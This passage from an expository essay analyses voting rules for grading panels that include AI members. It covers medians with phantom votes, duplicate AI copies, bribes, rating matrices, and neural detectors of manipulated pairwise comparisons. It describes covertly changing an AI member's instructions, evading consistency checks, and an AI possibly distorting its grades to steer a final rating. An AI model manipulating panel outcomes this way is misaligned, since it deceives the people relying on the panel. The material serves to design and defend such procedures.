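Equal numbers of phantoms at the two ends of the scale cancel out and leave the plain median. Four phantoms at 50 make 50 the default grade. The grade changes only if every member wants to move it in the same direction, and then it moves only as far as the most reluctant member wants. Here that member is Ana, at 60.

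Evenly spread phantoms protect minorities better than the plain median does. If three members report 0 and two report 100, phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80 give 40, the same as the mean. The plain median gives 0. Jennings and colleagues call the rule with evenly spread phantoms the linear median and prove that it is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional in this sense.

If the panel uses the mean and members keep revising their reports until nobody wants to change, the final mean equals the linear median of their honest grades, whatever those grades are. In this example, both AI members and Chen end up reporting 100, Ana reports 0, and Ben, who wants 65, reports 25. The mean is then 65, the same as with evenly spread phantoms. LeGrand and Cytron prove that this final mean always exists and is unique. They propose that the software calculate it directly from honest grades, so that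 members gain nothing by exaggerating.

Moulin also proved the converse, that rules of this kind are essentially the only strategy-proof ones. Weymark (2011) gives the exact statement in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*. If members report only their ideal points and the rule treats them alike, every strategy-proof rule for $n$ members is a median with $n+1$ phantoms. If the outcome must also be Pareto-optimal, $n-1$ phantoms are enough. Without that requirement, all six phantoms for the panel of five could be at 50, and the panel would get 50 whatever its members reported, even if they all wanted 80.

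Phantoms can also be used in the prize example, because all five members' rankings are single-peaked when the projects are ordered A, B, C. Three peaks are at A and two are at C, so the plain median picks A. Adding four phantoms at B makes B the winner, and Chen can't undo this by submitting the ranking A, C, B, because the rule uses only first choices. A strategy-proof compromise is therefore possible here, but somebody has to designate B as the default before the vote.

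In a vote between two options, phantoms are equivalent to a quota. Gershkov and colleagues note that if $m$ of the $n-1$ phantoms count in favor of a reform, it passes when at least $n-m$ real members support it. A panel of five that sets two phantoms to "pass" and two to "fail" uses ordinary majority rule. If it sets all four to "fail", passing requires a unanimous vote.

### Counting some votes more than once

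A group may want to give its human members more weight. If the panel counts each human vote twice, the list becomes 60, 60, 65, 65, 70, 70, 80, 82. The middle votes are 65 and 70, and taking the lower one gives a grade of 65. No member gains by lying under this rule, because a human's two votes always change together and the counting argument still applies.

Averaging the two middle votes would reward a false report. If everyone reported honestly, the grade would be 67.5, but Chen, who wants 70, could report 75. The middle votes would then be 65 and 75, which average 70. The panel therefore needs to decide in advance which middle vote to take.

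That choice affects which way two AI members can move the result. With the lower middle vote, they can't raise the result above the human median of 65, even if they both grade above all the people. But if they both grade below 60, the fourth vote becomes 60, which lowers the result. With the upper middle vote, they can raise the result but not lower it.

Giving some members heavier weights can leave others with no influence. If each of the three human votes counts three times, the people cast nine votes and the two AI members cast two. The median, which is the sixth of the eleven votes, then always belongs to the middle person, whatever grades the AI members give. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, call a member with no influence a "dummy". An organisation using such a rule could truthfully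 announce that its AI members vote, even though their votes could never change the result.

### Copies and the number of seats

Like May's theorem, the proof that the median is strategy-proof takes the list of members as given. If the organiser of the panel adds two more copies of the AI member that reported 82, the reports become 60, 65, 70, 80, 82, 82 and 82, and the median rises from 70 to 80. Nobody has submitted a false report, but the panel's grade is now only 2 points below the original AI member's.

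The mean rises less, from 71.4 to 74.4. The median resists exaggeration because it depends only on the order of the reports, but that also makes it vulnerable to copies here. Two extra votes at the top move the median up one place, from 70 to the next grade on this panel, 80.

Economists and computer scientists study the problem as *false-name* voting, usually with the example of placing a facility such as a library along a street. *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* (2026) traces research on false-name voting without payments to a 2011 paper by Todo and colleagues, who let one agent take part under several identities. In an example from *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018), a voter can move a facility to a place he prefers by misreporting his location, or by reporting it honestly and sending a second report under a false name. An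 AI's operator might not need a false name if the group openly allows several copies of the AI to take part.

Under some rules, members cannot gain by submitting extra reports. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) credits earlier researchers with describing every rule that has this property and is also efficient for single-peaked preferences on a line. One such rule takes the median of the lowest report, the highest report and a default fixed in advance. With a default of 50, it gives the panel 60, as the four phantoms at 50 did. A duplicate report, such as a second one at 82, has no effect because it changes neither the lowest nor the highest. An extra report below the lowest or above the highest could only move the result towards the default, which never helps a member who wanted it further away. But, like fallback bargaining, the rule gives a lone member great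 power. If a hundred graders report 90 and one reports 55, the grade is 55.

Allowing *one vote per model family* is less drastic. Suppose the panel's two AI members share a family, and the family's vote is the lower middle of its members' grades. The group's votes are then 60, 65, 70 and 80, and the lower middle vote is 65. Adding two more copies raises the family's vote to 82, but the group's result stays at 65.

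This remedy has several drawbacks. Somebody must decide what counts as a family, which is difficult when companies adapt one another's models and don't always disclose it. Two systems from one family may have examined different evidence, and merging their votes discards some of it. Systems from different families may make the same mistakes, so merging votes within families can still leave too many. An operator who wants more influence can use models from several makers.

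A group could instead fix the AI members' combined weight at, say, two votes, however many of them there are. Four AI members then have half a vote each, so the median stays at 70. Copies can still outvote other AI members within that share, and adding a new, independent AI system reduces the weight of each system already there.

| Rule | Honest reports | Member at 82 reports 100 | Two more copies report 82 |
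|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.4 | 75 | 74.4 |
| Plain median | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Evenly spread phantoms, respaced for seven members | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Each human vote counted twice, lower middle vote | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Default of 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One vote per model family, lower middle vote | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| AI members share two votes | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Under the plain median, the panel's grade is 65 with no AI members, 70 with the original two and 80 with two more copies. If the members chose the number of AI members after seeing the grades, Ana and Ben would vote for none and Chen would vote for two, because they would really be voting on the grade. Fixing the number before anyone sees the project helps, but an organiser who already knows that a model tends to grade generously could still use the number to influence the grade.

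### Coalitions

Several members could also lie together. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, explain that on one scale the median rule, with or without phantoms, is *group strategy-proof*, meaning that no set of members can coordinate false reports so that all of them gain. This follows from the earlier proof. Members on opposite sides of the median can't agree on which way to move it. If they are all on the same side, a majority of the reports comes from outside the coalition and keeps the median in place. Even if both AI members reported 100, the grade would still be 70.

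With grades on several criteria, only a weaker guarantee holds. Some groups may be able to gain by lying together, but Peleg and Sudhölter prove that any agreement to do so is unstable, because some members would do better by breaking it.

These results cover coalitions in which everyone prefers the new outcome, but not bribes. If somebody pays Chen to report 80, the median rises to 80, and Chen accepts a worse grade in return for the money. Trading favours across decisions works the same way, for example if Chen raises one grade in exchange for help with another project. Changing an AI member's instructions may be cheaper than bribing a person and harder for the rest of the panel to detect. Moving an AI member's report from 80 to 100 doesn't change the median, but moving it from 80 to 50 lowers the median to 65.

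### What the members have to want

Strategy-proof rules encourage members to report the outcome they *want* without exaggerating, but that outcome may not be the grade they think the work deserves. Suppose Chen believes a project is worth 70 but wants it to fail because a rival's student wrote it. Chen's ideal grade is 0, and these preferences are single-peaked, so reporting 0 counts as honest, even though it lowers the median to 65.

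The theorems also assume that members already know what result they want. If Ana cares only about accuracy and thinks the AI members may have noticed something she missed, she has no fixed peak, because her ideal result depends on their grades. The assumption therefore fits a disagreement over a thermostat setting better than an attempt to pool evidence.

Sometimes members' preferences have more than one peak. Barberà and colleagues give an example with two members and four levels, where the rule is equivalent to a median with one phantom on level 3. One member wants level 1. The other ranks level 4 first, then 1, 2 and 3. A juror might have this ranking if they think a candidate should get either the top award or none. If both members report honestly, the result is level 3, the second member's last choice. If the second member reports level 1 instead, the result is level 1, their second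 choice.

Other preferences have a dip instead of a peak. A resident may want a noisy train station as far away as possible, while a commuter wants it close. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Gallo, 2024) reviews results showing that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite impossibility applies again if every member may have any single-peaked or any single-dipped preference. Some useful rules still don't reward false reports if the group knows in advance which kind of preference each member has. A group might be able to learn this about its AI members by inspecting their instructions, though instructions don't fully determine how a system ranks outcomes.

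### Majority judgment

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed *majority judgment* to choose among several candidates. Every member gives each candidate a grade on a common verbal scale. A candidate's majority grade is the median of these grades, or the lower middle grade if the number of members is even. The candidate with the highest majority grade wins. If candidates tie, the group removes one copy of the majority grade from each tied candidate's grades and takes the median again, repeating this until the candidates differ.

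Suppose five members grade two projects on the scale Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor. Project P receives Excellent, Good, Good, Fair and Poor. Project Q receives four Goods and a Poor. Both have a majority grade of Good. After the group removes one Good from each, P's lower middle grade is Fair and Q's is still Good, so Q wins.

Members who want every project to receive the grade they think it deserves can't gain by manipulating a median, but members who care about which project wins sometimes can. Suppose the member who gave P its Excellent also gave Q one of its Goods. If this member changes Q's grade to Poor, Q still has a majority grade of Good, but after the first removal its lower middle grade is Poor. P's is Fair, so P now wins. With two projects, a simple majority vote would have removed this opportunity. With three or more projects and no restriction on preferences, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite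 theorem implies that some such opportunity is unavoidable unless one member dictates the result.

Majority judgment can also choose an option that most members rate below another. Suppose three members grade X Excellent, Fair and Poor, and grade Y, in the same order, Good, Poor and Good. Two of the three rate X above Y, but Y wins because it has the higher median. Supporters can reply that grades contain information that a head-to-head vote discards. This is a reasonable defence if everyone means roughly the same thing by "Good", which an organiser would want to check before giving an AI member a vote. Majority judgment has no special protection against copies, since it uses the same median.

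### An AI voter that breaks ties

In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) gives an AI system a vote for a much narrower purpose. Each member either proposes a policy on a one-dimensional scale, giving up their vote, or votes on other members' proposals. With an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the member whose ideal policy is the median makes a proposal, and the group adopts that ideal policy.

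An even number of members allows worse results. Gersbach describes four members with ideals at $-4$, $-3$, $3$ and $4$. The two extreme members propose their own ideals, each moderate votes for the nearer proposal, and a coin toss breaks the tie between $-4$ and $4$. No member can do better by changing only their own behavior, so the group can be stuck with an extreme policy.

Gersbach therefore adds an "AI voter" only when the number of real members is even. The procedure draws an ideal point for it from the range of possible policies, and it always votes. Gersbach proves that if the number of agents is odd and the group also compares the proposals in a series of pairwise votes, the only equilibrium is the one in which the median agent proposes. He likens the AI voter to the Speaker of Britain's House of Commons, who votes only to break a tie. The AI voter needs no expertise and is more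 like a phantom vote than a judge.

A tie-breaker can still have a lot of power. If Chen left the panel, the remaining grades would be 60, 65, 80 and 82. Under the median rule, adding an AI voter at 75 would make the result 75, and any grade it gave between 65 and 80 would become the group's grade. The further apart the two middle grades are, the more choice it has. In Gersbach's own procedure, an AI voter whose ideal lies between those of the two middle members is itself the median agent, but it always votes and so can't make the proposal that the equilibrium seems to require. A fixed rule to take the lower middle grade would also resolve the panel's tie, without giving anyone an extra vote.

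### People who misreport anyway

People may lie even under a rule that has been proved never to reward lying. In *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, Núñez and Xefteris (2017) cite four experimental studies (Kagel and Levin, 1993; Attiyeh and colleagues, 2000; Kawagoe and Mori, 2001; Cason and colleagues, 2006) as evidence that strategy-proof rules may not lead a large share of people to reveal what they want. The experiments tested auctions and schemes for funding public goods, in which participants make payments. They give good reason to doubt that people will always see the advantage of honesty, but they don't show how often members of a grading panel would lie under the median rule.

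The median rule also gives members only a weak reason to be honest. If all five members of the panel report 50, the median is 50, and no single member can change it. This is an equilibrium even though every member wants at least 60, because switching to an honest report alone would neither help nor hurt a member.

Núñez and Xefteris respond with a ballot on which each member approves a range of outcomes instead of naming one. The rule then takes the median, or some other fixed point, of all the approvals combined. In their simplest example, three members have ideals at 0, 20 and 100 on a scale of 0 to 100. In equilibrium, the first two approve everything from 0 to 33.3, the third approves everything from 33.3 to 100, and the result is 33.3. Every equilibrium leads to this result. The median rule with phantoms at 33.3 and 66.7 would give the same result, and Núñez and Xefteris design another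 version of their rule that reproduces the plain median. But members now have to anticipate the outcome to choose the right range, whereas under the median rule they only need to know their own ideal. People who don't see that honesty is safe under the median rule may find this even harder.

Many false reports do no harm under the median rule, whereas any one member's exaggeration changes the mean. If Ana reports 0 instead of 60 and the AI member at 82 reports 100, the median grade stays at 70. A member who wants a grade above or below the median can exaggerate in that direction by any amount without changing the result.

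A false report in the other direction can change the result. If Ana thinks the project deserves 60 but reports 75 because the AI members gave it 80 and 82, the median rises from 70 to 75. This isn't manipulation, because she gains nothing from it. The proof doesn't rule it out, since it shows only that a false report can't bring the result closer to what she wanted. Blind voting, in which members submit their grades before seeing anyone else's, would hide the AI grades that prompted her to change hers. Testing is needed to find out whether AI members report honestly.

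## Proofs and procedures for assessment on several criteria

The proof that the median is strategy-proof covers a single grade. Panels often grade several things, such as an essay's content and its style, and then combine the grades into a total. Taking the median on each criterion doesn't always make the total strategy-proof.

### Two criteria and one total

Suppose three judges grade an essay from 1 to 3 on content and style, and the total is the average of the two grades.

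| | Content | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third judge | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The median is 1 for content and 2 for style, so the total, which is their average, is 1.5. The first judge thinks the essay deserves 2.5. If this judge reports 3 for style instead of 2, the median for style rises to 3 and the total rises to 2, which is closer to 2.5.

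The proof for the median assumes that a member has a fixed ideal on the scale being used. The first judge thinks the style deserves a 2 but cares about the total. With content at 1, the total reaches 2.5 only if style gets a 4, so the judge reports the highest grade allowed. A judge who cares about each grade separately, perhaps because the student will read them as feedback, has no reason to lie here.

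To benefit from lying, the first judge also needs some idea of how the second will grade. If the second judge had given content a 3, the honest total would have been 2.5, and exaggerating the style grade would have raised it to 3, past the first judge's ideal. Blind voting therefore gives some protection, though less if a judge can predict an AI member's grades.

The panel could instead take the median of the judges' own totals, which is 2. Totals lie on a single scale, so a judge who cares only about the total can't gain by misreporting it. But a student who appealed would find that a total of 2 doesn't follow from the agreed grades of 1 and 2. Medians therefore can't guarantee a total that both follows from the criterion grades and gives no judge anything to gain by distorting it. Means are always consistent, since the average of the mean grades (1.67 and 2) equals the mean of the three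 totals (1.83), but they reward exaggeration on every criterion.

Legal scholars call a yes-or-no version of this problem the *doctrinal paradox*. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. One judge believes both, another believes only that there was a contract, and the third believes only that the defendant broke whatever agreement existed. A majority accepts each condition, but only one of the three judges would hold the defendant liable.

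Whether it matters more that the grades explain the total or that the procedure resists manipulation probably depends on what the total is for. Feedback to a student is much less useful if the grades don't explain the total. In a competition where judges may have favourites, resistance to manipulation seems more important.

### Integrated rating mechanisms

Another weakness of an average is that excellent style can make up for missing content. The control theorist Vladimir Burkov and his colleagues in Moscow developed the *integrated rating mechanism*, which lets a group decide when one grade may compensate for another. Its early uses included rating Soviet instrument-making enterprises in the 1980s.

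*Integrated Rating Mechanism*, a Russian-language guide, explains how to set up such a mechanism. The organisers first put every criterion on a common scale, for instance from 1 to 4. They convert measurable quantities, such as profit, by a fixed formula and ask experts to grade the rest. They then arrange the criteria in a tree that sets the order for combining the grades, two at a time. For each junction of the tree, they write a *rating matrix*, a table that gives the combined grade for every pair of grades.

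In the guide's example, an object has grades of 2, 3 and 2 on three criteria. One matrix combines the second and third grades into a 3. The other matrix, shown here, combines that 3 with the first criterion's 2 and gives a final rating of 2.

| Combined grade on criteria 2 and 3 | Criterion 1 = 1 | Criterion 1 = 2 | Criterion 1 = 3 | Criterion 1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
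| 3 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

This matrix gives the first criterion priority. A 4 on it and a 1 on the others produce a 3, while a 1 on it and a 4 on the others produce only a 2. Organisers could fill the whole first column with 1s so that no score on the other criteria compensates for failing the first.

Small matrices also leave the group fewer entries to fill in. With $k$ grades and $m$ criteria, a complete table of every combination has $k^m$ entries, whereas a tree of small matrices has $k^2(m-1)$, as Alekseev (2024) notes in *Application of Integrated Rating Mechanisms to the Control of Technical Systems*. For five criteria with four grades each, that is 64 entries instead of 1,024. However, a tree can't represent every possible rule, because some complete tables can't be broken down into small matrices.

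### Filling a matrix by vote

Members may disagree about what the matrices should contain. Burkov, Iskakov and Korgin (2008), in *Application of generalized median schemes*, connect assessment on several criteria with median rules of the kind Moulin described. They call the subject "active expertise", meaning assessment by experts who may have a stake in the result. For a single criterion, Korgin and Korepanov (2020) prove in *Synthesis of the optimal mechanism of active expertise* that a designer can always find an optimal strategy-proof substitute for the rule that would be best if all experts were honest, under standard assumptions about that rule, and that the substitute is a median with phantom votes.

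To apply this to a rating matrix, each member fills in a whole matrix, and software takes the median for each cell. Suppose Ana, Ben and an AI member want to combine grades for organisation and style into one grade for form. Each cell below lists their reports in that order, followed by the median.

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation 1 | 1, 1, 1 → **1** | 2, 1, 1 → **1** | 2, 2, 1 → **2** |
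| Organisation 2 | 1, 1, 2 → **1** | 2, 2, 2 → **2** | 3, 3, 2 → **3** |
| Organisation 3 | 2, 1, 3 → **2** | 3, 2, 3 → **3** | 3, 3, 3 → **3** |

The AI member's matrix repeats the grade for organisation and ignores style. The group's matrix treats the two criteria alike, although no member's own matrix does. It also never lowers the form grade when organisation or style improves. The group's matrix always has this property if every member's matrix has it, because a median can't fall when none of the reported grades falls.

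Copies of a member do more damage here than in a vote on one project. If the organiser adds two more copies of the AI member, the three identical members hold three of the five votes in every cell, and the group's matrix becomes identical to the AI member's. Style then no longer counts in any project the group later assesses with that matrix.

Some groups want members to have unequal influence. *Application of Integrated Rating Mechanisms and Matrix Non-Anonymous Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Alekseev and Kataeva, 2021) first shows a problem with putting the members' ranks into the phantom votes. The designer needs one phantom for each way of dividing the members into those who report the maximum and those who report the minimum, which makes $2^n$ phantoms for $n$ members. This number is even, so if $n$ is also even, the median can fall between two reports, and the usual step of averaging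 them rewards false reports.

They handle unequal ranks by counting each member's report in proportion to the member's rank. If three members have ranks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the software counts their reports three, five and two times. It then adds nine phantoms and takes the median of all 19 votes in each cell. This is strategy-proof for the same reason as counting each human vote twice. Some ranks require many more votes. Ranks of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, for example, require 100 before the phantoms are added.

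Ranks can also give a false impression of influence. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a rank of 0.4 and an AI member has 0.2, so they have two, two and one votes respectively. Under the plain median, any two of the three members hold a majority, as they would with equal ranks, so the AI member's lower rank has no effect. The lower rank would affect the result if the median included evenly spread phantoms.

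### Why the final rating is still open to manipulation

Alekseev and Kataeva show that a member who cares about a single cell can't gain by misreporting it, but a member who cares about the final rating sometimes can. Suppose Ana's group uses a second matrix to combine form with content. A project has 3 for content, 3 for organisation and 1 for style, so the first matrix gives it 2 for form. For content 3 and form 2, Ana's second matrix gives 3, but Ben's and the AI member's give 2, so the final rating is 2. Ana's own matrices would give the project 3.

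Ana can't change the median in the second matrix, but her report is the middle one in the relevant cell of the first. If she reports 3 there instead of 2, the project gets 3 for form. Everybody agrees that 3 for content and 3 for form give a final rating of 3, so the project gets the rating she wanted. The lie also raises the form grade of every other project with the same organisation and style. It is most attractive when Ana already knows which projects the group will assess.

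This kind of manipulation is possible even with a single matrix if grades can fall between whole numbers, because the procedure then calculates the rating as a weighted average of up to four neighbouring cells. A member who has lost the vote in one of those cells can compensate by exaggerating in another, as the first judge did with content and style.

The result corrects the conclusion in Alekseev's (2019) *Stability Analysis of the Rating and Control Mechanism to Agent's Strategic Behavior* that the ratings were safe from manipulation. Alekseev imagined three company directors agreeing on a matrix for responding to risks and calculated ratings for 960 combinations of grades. In 354 of them, the group matrix's rating differed from the median of the ratings that the individual matrices, including the phantoms', would have given. He based his conclusion on most of the differences being below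 5%. Small differences may limit what a liar can gain, but they don't show that the gain is zero.

Alekseev also had two groups of five specialists try the software in October 2019, and only one person misreported. This is weak evidence that lying is rare, since ten people is a small sample and some of them may not have noticed an opportunity to lie. The trial also doesn't show whether lying would have benefited them.

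Alekseev and Kataeva's remedy is a combined mechanism. The software uses each member's own matrices to calculate that member's rating of the project, then takes the median of these ratings, with phantoms if the group wants them. In the example, Ana's rating is 3. The AI member gives form a 3, so its rating is also 3. Ben gives form a 1, which, combined with a 3 for content, might produce a rating of 2. The median without phantoms is 3. Ana now has no reason to lie, because honest matrices already produce the rating she wants counted as hers.

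The combined mechanism doesn't resolve the dilemma. The group's agreed matrices still give the project a 2, so they can't explain its rating of 3. Alekseev and Kataeva acknowledge that the group could simply ask each member for a final rating. They keep the matrices because they show how each member trades one criterion against another, and a manager can work backwards from them to find which combinations of grades would satisfy a given member. For an AI member, this might be the most useful part of the procedure. People could read its matrix before giving it a vote, then check whether its ratings of real projects match the matrix.

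Members could still submit false matrices that produce their true ratings, so the matrices are reliable only if members choose to fill them in honestly. An instrument-making company in Perm, where Kataeva headed the project management office, was testing a prototype. Alekseev and Kataeva do not report how the company's managers behaved in the trial.

### Leaving a criterion to other members

A specialist may be able to judge only some of the criteria. *The Matrix Anonymous Generalized Median Schemes with Delegation* (Alekseev and Korgin, 2016) proposes two ways for the specialist to leave the rest to others.

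In one version of delegation, the software calculates the result without the expert and enters it as the expert's report. Alekseev and Korgin prove that this never changes the outcome, so delegating this way is equivalent to abstaining. In one cell of their example, the permitted range is 3 to 4, and three experts report 3, 3 and 4. Evenly spaced phantom votes at 3.33 and 3.67 make the median 3.33. If a fourth expert delegates, the software adds a report of 3.33 and respaces the phantom votes at 3.25, 3.5 and 3.75. The median of all seven votes is still 3.33. This version is compatible with blind voting as long as the software calculates the report after everyone else has voted.

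In the other version, the specialist's matrix repeats the grade on the criterion the specialist understands, as the AI member's matrix did with organisation, and this does change the outcome. For grades of 3 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, the other three experts' result is 1.67. Adding the specialist changes it to 2 if the specialist claims to understand only the first criterion, and to 1.5 if only the second. Alekseev and Korgin warn that an expert could claim not to understand a criterion in order to reduce its weight. A group could unintentionally cause the same distortion if it appointed an AI member to assess only language and filled in the rest of its matrix this way.

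Group members can also vote on the tree. In *Identifying the Preferences of a Group of Agents in Multi-Criteria Choice Problems*, Alekseev considers members who report both which criteria they would combine first and what the matrices should contain.

### Comparing options in pairs

Many people find it easier to compare two projects than to grade one. In the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, a judge states for every pair of options how many times better one is than the other. The judge can compare criteria in the same way to find their weights.

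Let $c_{ij}$ be how many times better a judge considers option $i$ than option $j$, so $c_{ji} = 1/c_{ij}$. Suppose the judge considers A twice as good as B, B twice as good as C, and A four times as good as C. One common method takes the geometric mean of each option's row of comparisons, which gives 2 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. As shares of the total, these are 57%, 29% and 14%.

The comparisons are consistent, because twice B times twice C makes four times C. In general, consistency means that $c_{ij}c_{jk} = c_{ik}$ for any three options. People rarely achieve it exactly, so Saaty defined an index

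$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons, which equals $n$ if the comparisons are perfectly consistent. Dividing $CI$ by its average for random tables gives the *consistency ratio*. Saaty's advice was to reject a table with a ratio above 0.1.

A judge who lies to make B win fails this test if they change only one comparison, rating B twice as good as A, because the ratio rises to about 0.2. The judge can pass by making each of B's comparisons double A's, which rates B twice as good as A and eight times as good as C. B's share then rises to 62%, and the table is still perfectly consistent.

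### Detecting manipulated comparisons

*Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (2022) described detecting manipulation as a problem that researchers had not properly addressed. In *Detection of decision-making manipulation in the pairwise comparisons method* (2024), Strada, Ernst and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise three kinds of attack. In the *naive* attack, the judge gives the favoured option the same high value against every rival. In the *basic* attack, the judge copies the leading option's comparisons and multiplies them by a constant, as the careful liar did. In the *advanced* attack, the judge does the same but stops as soon as the favoured option is ahead.

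Strada and colleagues generated tables artificially by choosing random weights, calculating the consistent comparisons, adding some disturbance and then applying an attack. They attacked 10,000 tables for each attack and each table size from five to nine options. They trained a separate network for each kind of attack, using 80% of the samples for training and 20% for testing.

The networks performed poorly on the raw comparisons. What helped was a signal computed from every set of three options, the determinant of their 3 × 3 table. For comparisons of this kind it works out as

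$$d = t + \frac{1}{t} - 2, \qquad t = c_{ij}\,c_{jk}\,c_{ki}$$

so $d$ is zero if the three comparisons are consistent and positive otherwise. With this signal, the detection rates in per cent were:

| Options | Naive attack | Basic attack | Advanced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89 | 99 | 93 |
| 7 | 98 | about 100 | 92 |
| 9 | about 100 | 99 | 90 |

When the networks instead used each comparison's deviation from the final weights, detection of the basic attack fell from 86% with five options to 58% with nine. Determinants may work better because, in the basic attack, the favourite, the former leader and any third option are always perfectly consistent with one another, so $d$ is exactly zero for all these sets of three. This pattern would be very unlikely in a table filled in honestly with some noise. But a liar who knew this could hide the pattern by adding a little noise, and Strada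 and colleagues didn't test attackers who try to avoid detection.

They also don't report a separate rate of false alarms, which matters a lot in practice. Suppose one judge in a hundred manipulates, and a detector catches 93% of them but also flags 7% of honest judges. Only about one flagged judge in eight would have manipulated. A flag from such a detector could justify asking a judge for an explanation but not removing the judge's vote.

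Related work measures how hard manipulation is. *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives* (2023) gives a method for estimating this difficulty for any two options. In *Establishing a leader in a pairwise comparisons method*, Szybowski, Kułakowski and colleagues (2024) provide two algorithms that tie two options, after which a slight further change decides the winner. They also simulate how the number of options and the inconsistency of the table affect how easy this is.

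Detection applies to one judge's table at a time, but a panel has to combine several. Taking the median of each comparison brings back the dilemma, because the medians can contradict one another even when each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge finds A four times as good as B and C, which are equal. Another finds A and B equal, and both four times as good as C. A third finds all three equal. The medians make A equal to B and B equal to C, but A four times as good as C. The geometric mean of the judges' comparisons avoids this contradiction but, like the ordinary mean of grades, lets any judge pull the result by exaggerating.

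### AI members in these procedures

None of these papers tests a panel that includes an AI system, so how well the procedures work when people and AI systems judge together is unknown. The proofs can't show whether a given system aims for accurate grades on each criterion or for a particular final rating. Researchers could test this by having the system grade the same essays twice and telling it only the second time how the panel will combine the grades. If its grades on the criteria changed more than they do between repeat runs without that information, it would be taking the final rating into account.

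*Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) briefly accepts that people can combine AI tools with pairwise comparisons, but warns that these tools may mislead decision makers in poorly structured fields where there are no credible texts to learn from. It does not measure this risk. It also studies how well different patterns of comparison withstand experts' errors, partly because comparing every pair is so much work. Nine options need at least 8 comparisons, and a full set has 36. An AI member could easily make all 36, but this would add little accuracy if it made the same mistake each time.

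The detectors could also misclassify tables from AI members. A system that scores every option and then calculates the comparisons from its scores would submit a perfectly consistent table, with every determinant at zero. The honest tables used to train Strada and colleagues' networks all contained some inconsistency, so the networks might classify a perfectly consistent table as a basic attack.

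## Models of how much an AI vote adds to accuracy

A panel that is safe from manipulation can still give the wrong answer. Its error rate depends on how accurate its members are and how often they make mistakes on the same cases.

Condorcet's jury theorem covers the simplest case. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and its accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as the jury grows. If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

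The same arithmetic gives the value of an AI member. If two people are each right with probability $p$ and an AI member with probability $q$, and all errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q$$

The AI member's vote matters only when the two people disagree, which happens in 32% of cases if both are right 80% of the time. Each percentage point of AI accuracy therefore adds about a third of a point to the panel's. An AI member that guesses at random leaves the panel at 80%, no better than one person. One that is right 95% of the time brings the panel to 94.4%, slightly below its own accuracy. The AI system does better alone once its accuracy exceeds about 94.1%.

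Adding members can also make a group less accurate. If two members who are right 60% of the time join three who are right 80% of the time, the accuracy of the majority vote falls from 89.6% to 86.9%, even though the newcomers are better than chance.

### Errors that members share

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model a committee of AI systems that accepts or rejects proposals, such as claims to certify or code to merge. Each member's vote depends on the sum of two random parts, one common to all members and one of its own. The correlation $\rho$ is the proportion of the variation that comes from the common part. Adding members averages out their individual parts but leaves the common part as it was. If each member is right with probability $a > 1/2$, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

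$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the committee grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $a = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$ this is 13.9%. Three independent judges of the same accuracy err only 10.4% of the time, so they beat any number of members with this correlation. Li and Hai also prove that with correlated errors no other way of counting the votes can bring the loss to zero, however large the committee. As the correlation approaches 1, every threshold rule for a committee of fixed size performs like a single member.

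The correlation between members' errors can differ between good and bad proposals. AI systems that learned from similar text may all accept the same popular misconception but make more varied mistakes about true claims. Unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence for a proposal than a split vote. Suppose three AI members approve good proposals independently, 80% of the time each. One bad proposal in ten repeats a misconception that all three accept, and they approve the other bad proposals independently, 10% of the time each. Exactly two approvals are then about 16 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, but three approvals are only about 5 times as likely. If good and bad proposals are equally common, a group that requires odds of at least 10 to 1 that a proposal is good should accept one with two approvals and reject one with three.

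### How many approvals to require

Majority rule treats accepting a bad proposal and rejecting a good one as equally serious, which is seldom true. Li and Hai measure a rule's loss as the share of good proposals it rejects plus $\kappa$ times the share of bad proposals it accepts, where

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{share of bad proposals} \times \text{cost of accepting one}}{\text{share of good proposals} \times \text{cost of rejecting one}}$$

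Suppose five independent members each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. Exactly three approvals are 2.3 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, four are 28 times as likely, and five 336 times. The group should accept a proposal when this likelihood ratio is at least $\kappa$. If good and bad proposals are equally common and accepting a bad one does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, $\kappa$ is 4 and the group should require four approvals. If only one proposal in ten is bad, $\kappa$ falls to 0.44, and three approvals are enough.

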